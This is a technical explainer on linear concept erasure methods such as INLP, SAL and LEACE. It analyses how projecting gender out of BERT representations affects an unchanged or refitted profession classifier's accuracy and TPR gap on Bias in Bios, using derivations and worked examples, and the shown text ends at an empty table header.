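# Using an unchanged classifier after linear concept erasure: accuracy, robustness and leakage

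## What is linear concept erasure, and what does it mean to leave the classifier unchanged?

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the vectors of numbers that a machine-learning model computes, so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender. The edit multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. It is applied after training and doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers use it to make decisions depend less on a protected attribute, or to test whether a model relies on a piece of information by removing it. In both cases, a later component has to use the edited vectors, and often that component is a classifier trained on the unedited ones.

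### Predicting profession from a biography

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the dataset that much of this literature tests on. They searched sixteen crawls of the public web, from 2014 to 2018, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. The median biography has 72 tokens (roughly, words). The gender label comes from the pronouns in the text, so it is binary and misdescribes some people. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. The data is split into 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. Later papers do not all use identical data. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues,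 2020) had 393,423 biographies because some had disappeared from the web.

Deleting first names and pronouns from a text leaves other signs of gender spread through the wording, which is a reason to remove gender from the vectors instead of the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted these words and then trained a neural network to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample balanced by gender and occupation. It was right 68.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

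A text encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns each biography into a representation x, a vector of several hundred numbers. A linear classifier then computes a score (or logit) for each profession k,

s_k = w_k · x + c_k,

by multiplying every number in x by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The profession with the highest score is the prediction. A linear classifier for gender works the same way, and very well: Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, recovered gender from BERT's representations with 99.32% accuracy, against 53.52% for always guessing the more frequent gender.

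### What the projection has to remove

Let z be the attribute, here gender coded as 0 or 1. The covariance between z and one coordinate of x is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the coordinate tends to be higher when z is 1, and zero if there is no linear trend. Stacking these covariances for all coordinates gives the vector Σxz (or a matrix, if the attribute has several categories). For a binary attribute

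Σxz = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where p is the share of people with z = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean representations of the two groups. So the covariance is zero exactly when the two means coincide.

Linear guardedness is the state in which no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

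- No linear predictor of z has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss (cross-entropy, the loss in logistic regression, is one).
- All groups have the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with z.
- Every linear score has the same average in all groups.

The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's mean point. If men and women share a mean point, any linear predictor of gender therefore gives both the same average score. Variation around that average cannot lower the average of a convex loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well. Because only the means are matched, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser and does not automatically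 extend to new data.

The eraser itself is an affine map, r(x) = Px + b. Adding a constant does not affect a covariance, so the covariance after the edit is simply PΣxz, and guardedness comes down to one equation:

PΣxz = 0.

In practice P is almost always a projection, a matrix that has the same effect whether it is applied once or twice. For example, casting a shadow on flat ground moves each point along the direction of the sunlight until it meets the ground. The direction of the light is the kernel, the set of directions that the projection sends to zero, and the ground is the range, the subspace where all outputs lie. The projection is orthogonal if the sun is directly overhead and oblique otherwise.

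The equation PΣxz = 0 requires the kernel of P to contain Σxz but puts no condition on the range of P. Suppose that representations have two coordinates, both with mean zero, and that the group means differ only in the first. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂) erases the attribute, and so does the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), since neither output depends on x₁. The first map sends the point (3, 2) to (0, 2), and the second sends it to (1, 2). A classifier with fixed weights will generally score those two points differently, so the choice of range matters when the classifier is left unchanged. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) use this freedom in SPLINCE, a method that also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

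### How the main methods find it

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the data's component along that classifier's weight vector, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT's representations of the biographies. A trained classifier's weights do not generally point along Σxz, so a round can leave part of the attribute behind while removing something else. The number of rounds also doesn't measure how many dimensions the attribute occupies. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) gives a case where the number of rounds is one or two depending on the coordinates, although the number of dimensions that guarding requires stays the same.

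Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats the problem as a game in which some optimisation steps adjust a linear predictor to lower its loss on the attribute, and others adjust an orthogonal projection of fixed rank to raise that loss. Orthogonal projections of a given rank do not form a convex set, so RLACE relaxes the problem by searching over their convex hull. On the biographies, removing one dimension with RLACE reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.32% to 52.48%. Removing one dimension with INLP left it at 98.98%, and INLP had to remove about a hundred to reach a level similar to RLACE's.

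Spectral attribute removal (SAL) starts from the covariance directly. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, take the singular value decomposition of Σxz, which yields orthogonal directions ordered by how strongly they covary with the attribute, and drop the leading ones:

P = I − UUᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the dropped directions. If U includes every direction that covaries with the attribute, guardedness follows. A binary attribute has only one, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and the formula becomes P = I − δδᵀ/(δᵀδ). Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed this version under the name mean projection, and found that one such projection guarded gender in word vectors where INLP took 10 to 15. It is also fast. On BERT representations of the biographies, Shao and colleagues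 needed 0.35 seconds to compute SAL and 35 minutes for INLP.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the guarding affine map that changes the representations least in mean square. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. The whitening matrix W = (Σxx^½)⁺, built from the covariance matrix Σxx of the representations, rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no two coordinates correlate. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣxz, and the sign ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a stand-in for the inverse when a matrix has none. Step by step, LEACE centres x, whitens it, isolates the part that covaries with the attribute, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x.

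LEACE is usually an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in its range, but the range can also be chosen here, and a well-chosen one can lie closer to the data. In the two-coordinate example, mean projection sets x₁ to zero. If x₁ is on average half of x₂, LEACE instead gives (x₂/2, x₂), replacing x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂. LEACE also removes few dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 without fully erasing the categories.

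### The choices after projection

The profession classifier learned its weights from x, but after erasure it receives r(x). Leaving it unchanged means keeping every w_k and c_k and computing the scores w_k · r(x) + c_k. Refitting means retraining the final linear classifier on the projected representations while keeping the encoder fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced INLP, refit the classifier because they expected the old weights to work less well after the loss of dimensions. Shao and colleagues also refit it.

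Fine-tuning continues the training of the network that produces x. The new representations may covary with the attribute along new directions. If they do, the old projection no longer removes all linear information about the attribute, and it has to be refitted too. A projection may also need refitting without any training, because an edit at one layer changes what all later layers compute. To erase at every layer, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers in sequence, each on the output of layers already edited.

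The word "frozen" can be confusing here. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* freezes the encoder in its "BERT-frozen" setting but retrains the profession classifier after the projection, so results under that label are for a refitted classifier.

Refitting a logistic regression takes little computation, but it can be impractical for other reasons. It requires examples with known professions, whereas INLP, RLACE, SAL and LEACE need only examples with known gender, and perhaps not many. In a sentiment task, Shao and colleagues fitted SAL using attribute labels for 5,000 of 100,000 training examples and, with two directions removed, got nearly the same result as with the full set. The representations may also feed a deployed product or an outside service whose weights the person doing the erasure cannot change. With language models, the obstacle is more often size, and Holstege and colleagues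 consider retraining the last layer typically infeasible because of limited computing power or data.

Researchers who study what information a fixed model uses need to keep its classifier unchanged. In amnesic probing, for example, they erase part of speech from a language model's representations and measure how much worse its word predictions become. If they retrained the classifier, the new weights could compensate by using other information, and the measurement would then describe a different model. The erasure must also be precise, because if the projection damages unrelated information, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn, researchers may wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the loss of part of speech.

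### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier gets right. It can hide failure on a small group, which worst-group accuracy is meant to expose. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise the worst loss over pre-defined groups instead of the average loss. In erasure experiments the groups are usually the combinations of task label and attribute, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. If the task is to tell professors from everyone else, and most professors in the training data are men, a classifier that relies on gender will do badly on female professors and on men in other jobs.

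The true positive rate (TPR) for a gender and a profession is the proportion of people of that gender in that profession whom the classifier labels correctly. The TPR gap is the difference between the genders:

gap(y) = P(ŷ = y | woman, y) − P(ŷ = y | man, y),

where y is the true profession and ŷ the predicted one. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a simple word-count classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those whom the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have widened an existing imbalance.

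Researchers combine the gaps for all 28 professions into one figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring stops gaps that favour women in some professions from cancelling gaps that favour men in others. Each profession counts equally, so the gap for the 1,406 rappers has the same weight as the gap for the 118,400 professors.

A small TPR gap means little unless accuracy is also reported, because a classifier that guesses at random has a small gap too. In one of Shao and colleagues' sentiment experiments, where the task label was strongly linked to the writer's ethnic group, INLP reduced the TPR gap from 0.40 to 0.01. Accuracy on this balanced two-way task fell from 72% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

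## What does the projection do to an unchanged classifier's scores?

The eraser and the linear score are both affine functions, so applying one after the other collapses into a single step. Write a single score as s(x) = w · x + a. (The constant, c_k earlier, becomes a here because c will stand for a covariance.) Given r(x) = Px + b as input, the unchanged classifier computes

s(r(x)) = w · (Px + b) + a = (Pᵀw) · x + (a + w · b),

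where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Projecting the representation therefore has the same effect as leaving it alone and giving the classifier the weights Pᵀw, with an adjusted constant. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, a study of editing the internal vectors of generative models, use the same fact to merge such edits into a model's weight matrices, so that they cost nothing when the model runs. Even though nobody has retrained the classifier, it treats a biography differently from before.

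### The effective weights

For every method, the effective weights Pᵀw have zero inner product with Σxz, because (Pᵀw) · Σxz = w · (PΣxz) = 0, so the score no longer covaries with the attribute. Many weight vectors meet that condition, and the range of the projection determines which one the classifier ends up with. Holstege and colleagues show that two projections P_A and P_B with the same kernel give an unchanged classifier the same predictions only if (P_A − P_B)ᵀw = 0, which will rarely hold if the projections were constructed without using w.

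Much of an edit may not affect the scores, because a final linear layer responds only to the component of the representation in the span of its weight vectors (*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, 2026). With 28 professions, that span has at most 28 dimensions, out of several hundred. The choice between professions j and k depends only on s_j − s_k, which is also a linear score, with weights w_j − w_k, so everything below about one score also applies to the comparison of two professions.

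An unchanged classifier's scores can change even when the attribute is still present. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, study edits that rescale directions around a fixed point without deleting any of them. If A is the rescaling matrix, an unchanged classifier with weights w effectively uses the weights Aᵀw, but a new classifier with the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w can recover every original score. Across three language models and seven traits, such as sycophancy, new linear classifiers distinguished text written with the trait from text written against it with a balanced accuracy of 0.893, both before and after the rescaling. After LEACE, it was 0.663. LEACE is a projection, which has no inverse, so new weights cannot undo it.

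### Keeping the mean in place

LEACE sets the constant b to μ − Pμ. Substituting this into the score gives

s(r(x)) = s(x) − w · (I − P)(x − μ).

Multiplying a vector by I − P gives the part that P removes. Each score changes by that part's contribution to the score, minus the average contribution. These differences average zero, so the average score does not change.

Without the constant, the classifier receives Px, and the formula gains a term:

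s(Px) = s(x) − w · (I − P)(x − μ) − w · (I − P)μ.

The last term is the same for everyone. Suppose the projection removes the first coordinate, which averages 10 and has a weight of 0.5 in the classifier. The classifier learned its constant on data where this coordinate added 5 points to scores on average. If the coordinate is set to 0, a person with an average first coordinate and a score of 3 now gets −2. If the threshold for a "yes" is zero, this person's decision flips. Setting the coordinate to its average of 10 instead would leave the score at 3.

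Each of the 28 professions has its own shift, w_k · (I − P)μ. Unless the shifts are equal, they change the professions' scores relative to one another by the same amounts in every biography. Refitting the classifier hides the problem because it learns new intercepts. Omitting the constant can also distort comparisons between erasers. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with a version of SAL that had no constant, inside unchanged language models. Some of the extra damage they found with SAL may therefore come from the missing constant rather than the orthogonal projection.

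Researchers who switch off parts of a network also have to choose what value to substitute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for a model's activations and mentions the mean as a popular substitute. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. For a single linear score, this means refitting one number, which requires task labels. If the original predictions were right on average, the mean is already the best constant under squared error, because substituting it leaves the average prediction unchanged. The best constant for a yes-or-no decision may be different.

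Another sensible reference point is the mean of the examples without the attribute. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) studies image classifiers that rely on artifacts, such as a band-aid in a photograph of a skin lesion. It builds on P-ClArC, which projects out the artifact's direction before the unchanged later layers and restores the average value along that direction for images without the artifact. If those images do not vary along the removed direction, the edit leaves them exactly as they were. Bareeva and colleagues found that this condition rarely holds, because artifact directions overlap with those of useful features. For gender there is no group without the attribute, and using one gender's mean as the reference would shift the average score of the whole population.

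### One direction to remove

For a binary attribute, write c for the vector Σxz. The formulas from here to the end of the four-point example are direct calculations from the definitions, not results quoted from a paper. Any projection that removes only the direction c has the form P = I − cuᵀ, where u is a vector with u · c = 1. The condition on u ensures that Pc = 0 and that P is a projection. With the mean correction, the score becomes

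s(r(x)) = s(x) − (w · c) × u · (x − μ).

The factor w · c is the covariance between the original score and the attribute, Cov(s, z). It depends on the classifier and is the same for everyone. The factor u · (x − μ) depends on the person and the choice of projection, but not on the classifier.

If a score has no covariance with gender, none of these projections changes it. In a blog post on differences in means, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on LEACE, proved the related result that any linear score that predicts a binary attribute better than a constant has a positive inner product with the difference between the group means. Conversely, any score with a positive inner product can be rescaled and shifted so that it predicts the attribute better than a constant. So the scores that change are exactly those that carry some linear information about gender. INLP, however, may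 remove a hundred directions, and a score that never covaried with gender can lose weight along any of them.

The effect on the group averages is also the same for every projection in this family. Suppose the surgeon score is on average 2 points lower for women than for men, and 40% of the people are women. Erasure moves both groups to the overall average, so women's scores rise by 1.2 points on average and men's fall by 0.8. These averages are over all women and all men, so the scores of female and male surgeons may still differ. How individual scores move around the group averages depends on u.

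An orthogonal projection uses u = c/(c · c), which gives the effective weights

Pᵀw = w − [(w · c)/(c · c)] c.

This is w without its component along c. The formula does not include the covariance matrix of the representations, so the projection does not depend on how the removed direction correlates with other directions.

### What LEACE subtracts

LEACE does take account of it. Writing Σ for the covariance matrix Σxx (and using the pseudoinverse if it has no inverse), the general formula reduces for a binary attribute to u = Σ⁻¹c/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c). This expression has a simple reading. The least-squares linear prediction of the attribute from the representation is

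ẑ(x) = p + cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

where p is the average of z, and the variance of this prediction is cᵀΣ⁻¹c. The score after LEACE is therefore

s(r(x)) = s(x) − [Cov(s, z)/Var(ẑ)] × (ẑ(x) − p).

LEACE fits a least-squares prediction ẑ of the attribute z and subtracts Cov(s, z)/Var(ẑ) times that prediction from the score s. Because the covariance between ẑ and z equals Var(ẑ), this lowers the score's covariance with z by exactly Cov(s, z), bringing it to zero.

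Squaring the change and averaging gives the cost:

mean squared score change = Cov(s, z)² / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

LEACE removes a fraction ρ²/R² of the score's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the attribute z, and R² is the share of z's variance that the least-squares prediction ẑ explains. The fraction cannot exceed 1, because no linear score correlates with z more strongly than ẑ does.

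The damage is large when the score correlates with the attribute but the attribute is hard to predict linearly. A score whose correlation with the attribute is 0.3 (ρ² = 0.09) loses 10% of its variance if the representation predicts the attribute well (R² = 0.9), but 75% if R² is only 0.12. When R² is high, ẑ is close to z, and subtracting it removes little more than the difference between the groups. With a low R², ẑ is mostly other variation that covaries slightly with z, so LEACE has to subtract a large multiple of ẑ to cancel the covariance, which removes much of that other variation from the score too. Gender in biographies is a high-R² case, since a linear classifier recovers it from BERT's representations almost without error. An attribute that is only weakly indicated in the text would be a worse candidate for erasure if the classifier is left unchanged.

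An eraser that uses each person's label can avoid this extra change in scores. EleutherAI derived such a method, called oracle LEACE, which for a binary attribute adds (p − z)(μ₁ − μ₀) to each representation. Everyone in a group shifts by the same amount, and the mean squared score change is Cov(s, z)²/Var(z), the smallest possible for any edit that removes the covariance between score and attribute. The change under ordinary LEACE is 1/R² times as large because it has to estimate the label. However, oracle LEACE needs the label for every new input, and EleutherAI warns that the edited vectors can reveal more about the attribute to a nonlinear classifier than the originals did.

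For comparison, the mean squared change under the orthogonal projection is Cov(s, z)² × cᵀΣc/(c · c)². Its ratio to the cost of LEACE is

(cᵀΣc)(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)/(c · c)²,

which is never below 1 and does not involve w. On a given dataset, the orthogonal projection thus disturbs every affected score more than LEACE by the same factor. The factor equals 1 when c is a principal direction of the data, meaning that the coordinate along c is uncorrelated with all coordinates at right angles to it. Gaintseva and colleagues prove a special case: for data with zero mean, equal variance in all directions and no correlations, the usual way of projecting out a concept is already LEACE.

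### Four points

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the advantage of an oblique projection with a small example. X₁ and Z are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + Z. The representation is (X₁, X₂) and the attribute is Z. All means are zero, so no mean correction is needed. Only X₂ covaries with Z, so c = (0, 1). The orthogonal projection maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0), and LEACE maps it to (x₁, x₁). The mean squared edit is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

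Now add a task that their example does not have. Let the target be y = X₂ and the original classifier w = (0, 1) with no constant, so that it predicts y perfectly. (Strictly it is a regression, which makes the errors easy to follow.)

| Representation | Attribute z | Target and original score | Score after orthogonal projection | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
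| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The classifier uses only the second coordinate. The orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, so the effective weights are (0, 0) and the classifier outputs 0 for everyone. Its mean squared error is 2, which equals the variance of y, so it does no better than a constant. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of X₁, so the effective weights are (1, 0) and the mean squared error is 1. A refitted classifier could use the information in X₁ after either projection, but the unchanged classifier can use it only if the projection puts it in a coordinate the old weights already use.

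The general formulas give the same results. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). So cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 1, and with Cov(s, z) = 1 the predicted mean squared change in the score is 1 for LEACE. For the orthogonal projection, cᵀΣc = 2 and the predicted mean squared change is 2. The least-squares prediction of the attribute is X₂ − X₁, which equals Z, so R² = 1 and LEACE does as well here as the eraser that uses the labels. LEACE subtracts Z from the score X₁ + Z and leaves X₁.

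### The smallest change for every linear classifier

The advantage of LEACE in this example follows from a general theorem in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same map minimises the average of ‖r(x) − x‖²_M for every positive semidefinite matrix M, where ‖v‖²_M means vᵀMv and M sets how much movement in each direction counts. A positive semidefinite matrix is a symmetric matrix for which vᵀMv is never negative, so the theorem also covers matrices that give some directions no weight.

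They do not spell out the consequence for a fixed classifier, but it takes one substitution. Set M = wwᵀ. Then

‖r(x) − x‖²_M = (w · (r(x) − x))²,

which is the squared change in the score. Among all affine maps that linearly guard the attribute, LEACE therefore changes the score least in mean square. Since LEACE does not depend on M, the same map achieves this for every w at once. Whoever fits the eraser needs no access to the classifier's weights, and one eraser can serve several classifiers. The result also covers each difference s_j − s_k between two professions, and attributes with more than two categories.

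For a binary attribute z, a short independent check shows that no guarding affine map changes the score s with less variance than LEACE does. Let d(x) be the change such a map makes to the score. To remove the score's covariance with the attribute, d must satisfy Cov(d, z) = −Cov(s, z). Let ẑ be the least-squares prediction of z from x. Its error is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, including d, so Cov(d, ẑ) = Cov(d, z). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Cov(d, ẑ)² is at most Var(d) × Var(ẑ). Hence Var(d) is at least Cov(s, z)²/Var(ẑ), which is the variance of the change LEACE makes.

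The guarantee applies to affine maps and linear scores. If the unchanged part of the model has nonlinear layers, a small change in the representation can change the output a lot.

### Why accuracy can still fall

Accuracy depends on which side of a threshold a score falls, or on which of several scores is highest. A score's margin is its distance from the threshold, and the decision flips only if the score moves towards the threshold by more than that distance. If the threshold is 0, lowering a score of 10 by 3 doesn't change the decision, but lowering a score of 0.1 by 0.2 does. The mean squared change in scores doesn't account for margins. A flip may also correct a mistake by the original classifier, perhaps one it made because it relied on gender.

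The two measures agree under a common idealisation, in which the representations follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the average score. The share of decisions that flip is then arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the old and new scores. After LEACE, r = √(1 − ρ²/R²), the highest value any linearly guarding affine map can reach. Under these assumptions, LEACE therefore flips the fewest decisions of any guarding map that keeps the mean. A score that loses 10% of its variance has about 10% of its decisions flipped, and one that loses 75% has a third flipped.

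Other data can reverse the ranking, as in this constructed example with 22 points. Ten points lie at (1, 0), ten at (−1, 0), one at (5, −10) and one at (−5, 10). The classifier adds the two coordinates and predicts "yes" if the sum is positive, so the scores are 1 and −1 for the two groups of ten, and −5 and 5 for the two outliers. The attribute is 1 or −1. It has the same sign as the first coordinate for fifteen of the twenty ordinary points, and the opposite sign for the other five and both outliers, so only the second coordinate covaries with the attribute.

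The orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero. This leaves the twenty ordinary scores unchanged and flips the decisions on the two outliers. The mean squared score change is 9.1, all of it from the outliers. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with its best linear estimate from the first coordinate x₁, which is −10/7 times x₁, so the new score is −3/7 times x₁. The mean squared change drops to 2.6, but the decisions on all twenty ordinary points flip and only those on the two outliers stay the same. The squares of the two extreme scores outweigh those of the twenty ordinary ones, but every point counts equally toward accuracy.

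## Does refitting the classifier recover accuracy, and at what cost in fairness?

After a projection, a refitted classifier can use task information that the old weights miss. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios biographies and predicted the 28 professions with a logistic regression. Refitting recovered some accuracy but also brought back much of the gap between men and women.

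| Classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points, and refitting recovered 0.8 points. Erasure also narrowed the TPR gap by 0.114, but refitting widened it again by 0.074, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Refitting is therefore a poor tradeoff if the purpose of erasure was to narrow the gap.

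Before erasure, the gap in a profession correlated strongly with the share of women in it (0.867). The classifier tended to favour women in professions with many women and men in professions with few. After erasure, the correlation fell to 0.392. The paper gives no correlation for the refitted classifier, so it is unclear whether the gaps came back in the same professions.

The 77.3% in the middle row of the table almost certainly belongs to the original classifier, left unchanged, although the paper never says so outright. Belrose and colleagues write that they "fit" a logistic regression over the projected representations, which sounds like refitting, but a few lines later they report the effect of "re-fitting" the classifier on those same representations. If the first classifier had already learned from projected data, training it again in the same way should have changed nothing. The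 alternative is that both rows describe refitted classifiers that differ in some unreported setting.

### Why the gap can widen again

Guardedness gives women and men the same average score overall, but the TPR gap compares women and men within one profession, where their scores can still differ. As Ravfogel and colleagues note in *Null It Out*, a linear classifier that cannot recover gender from the whole dataset may still do better than guessing among nurses alone.

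An invented example shows how refitting can exploit such differences. There are 80 nurses and 20 surgeons among 100 women, and 20 nurses and 80 surgeons among 100 men. After erasure, one coordinate of the representation equals 1 for all 20 male nurses and for 20 of the 80 female nurses, and 0 for everyone else. Its average is 0.2 for both genders, so it passes the test for guardedness.

Suppose the old classifier gives this coordinate no weight and, after the projection, labels everyone a surgeon. Its accuracy is 50% and its TPR gap is zero in both professions. Everyone with a 1 is a nurse, so a refitted classifier will learn to label those 40 people as nurses, which raises accuracy to 70%. But it then correctly labels all the male nurses and only a quarter of the female ones, a TPR gap of −75 percentage points.

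The refitted classifier in this example uses a sign of being a nurse that is more common among male nurses. It doesn't use gender, and nobody could infer gender from the coordinate alone. The training loss depends only on how well the classifier predicts professions, regardless of who benefits, so the classifier will use any such sign that improves its predictions overall. The old weights were trained on the original representations and may or may not rely on that sign.

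This may explain the result in *LEACE*, but Belrose and colleagues did not test it. One could test it by measuring how well a linear classifier predicts gender within each profession after erasure, then checking whether refitting shifts weight towards the directions the gender classifier uses.

### Refitted classifiers after INLP

INLP's fairness results come from refitted classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues include refitting in their general procedure. Their account of the biographies experiment doesn't mention it, but they write in the instructions for their code that the BERT projection "requires the finetuning of the subsequent linear layer". They report no accuracy for an unchanged classifier, so we can't tell from their figures how much accuracy refitting recovered.

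They tested three representations of the biographies: word counts, summed word vectors from FastText (a method that assigns each word a fixed vector), and BERT.

| Representation | INLP rounds | Accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
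| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues' projection roughly halved the TPR gap, even though the classifier was refitted afterwards. LEACE followed by refitting reduced the gap by only a fifth. This is probably because Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier in each round on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession. Their projection therefore removed directions that separate women from men within professions, which are the differences that the TPR gap depends on. It also lowered accuracy more, by 5.7 percentage points after refitting, compared with 1.2 for LEACE. The comparison is rough because the two papers start from slightly different baselines.

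A projection cannot add information about professions, so the rise in accuracy for word counts must come from how the classifier learned. For example, with tens of thousands of word features, removing some directions may have reduced overfitting.

Word counts also show which words the projection affects, since each coordinate stands for one word. Ravfogel and colleagues multiplied the classifier's weights by the projection and compared the resulting effective weights with the originals. The weights of gender-biased words changed 1.23 times as much as those of the average word. "Ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, though some words high on the list had no obvious link to gender. All of these words remained in the texts, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted names and pronouns. After that deletion, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.71 with summed word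 vectors, compared with INLP's 0.425.

The accuracy that refitting can recover depends on how closely the task and the attribute are linked. In a controlled experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets using DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. The attribute was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. They kept both sentiments and both groups equally frequent overall, but varied the share of African American English among the happy tweets. In every condition, they retrained the final layer after INLP.

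With a share of 50%, so that sentiment and dialect were unrelated, erasure lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.16. With a share of 80%, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. When the link is that strong, much of the information that predicts sentiment also predicts dialect, and refitting the classifier cannot restore that information after erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which also measures fairness by training new classifiers on erased representations, cautions against using the TPR gap in such cases because strong debiasing inevitably harms the task.

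### Refitting makes the range irrelevant

Two projections with the same kernel but different ranges generally lead an unchanged classifier to different predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove that refitting the last layer after each projection, without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), removes these differences.

The reason is that each projected representation contains everything needed to compute the other. Let P_A and P_B be the two projections. The part of x that P_B removes lies in its kernel, and since P_A has the same kernel, P_A would have removed that part anyway. Hence

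P_A x = P_A(P_B x),

and the same holds with A and B swapped. In the earlier comparison with shadows, this is like holding two differently tilted boards under the same sun. The shadows have different shapes, but anyone who knows the angles can work out one from the other.

Now take any weights v for a classifier that reads P_A x. Its score is

v · P_A x = (P_Aᵀv) · P_B x,

so a classifier that reads P_B x can produce exactly the same score with the weights P_Aᵀv. Both refits therefore search the same set of scores, and if the loss has a single best set of predictions, both find it. For an attribute such as gender, the set contains every linear score that has no covariance with the attribute.

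Mean projection, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE share the kernel spanned by Σxz when they erase gender. Someone refitting without a penalty can therefore use whichever is most convenient. INLP usually removes more directions, so its kernel is larger and the theorem doesn't make it equivalent to the others.

The theorem is easy to check in the four-point example, where the representation is (X₁, X₁ + Z), the attribute is Z and the target is the second coordinate. The original weights gave a mean squared error of 2 after the orthogonal projection and 1 after LEACE. After the orthogonal projection, a refitted classifier receives (X₁, 0) and does best by giving the first coordinate a weight of 1. After LEACE it receives (X₁, X₁), and any two weights that add up to 1 are equally good. In both cases the refitted classifier predicts X₁ with an error of 1, so refitting halves the error after the orthogonal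 projection but does not reduce it after LEACE.

INLP behaves differently on these points. Its first classifier for Z has weights proportional to (−1, 1), because subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives Z exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves one dimension, which still covaries with Z, so a second round removes it too. The refitted classifier then receives the same input for everyone, and its error is 2.

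### A penalty on the weights brings the differences back

People often refit with a penalty. Logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies an L2 penalty by default. This adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages large weights, which usually helps on new data when there are few training examples.

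Two projections with the same kernel still allow the same scores under a penalty, but the weights needed to produce a given score may be larger after one projection than after the other. The penalised fits can therefore settle on different predictions. Holstege and colleagues examine this by varying the strength of the penalty. The four-point example shows the effect exactly. To predict βX₁ after the orthogonal projection, the classifier needs the weights (β, 0), and the penalty is λβ². After LEACE, it can split the weight evenly as (β/2, β/2), which halves the penalty. The best values of β are 1/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ/2), and they give these errors:

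| Penalty λ | Error after orthogonal projection and refitting | Error after LEACE and refitting |
|---|---|---|
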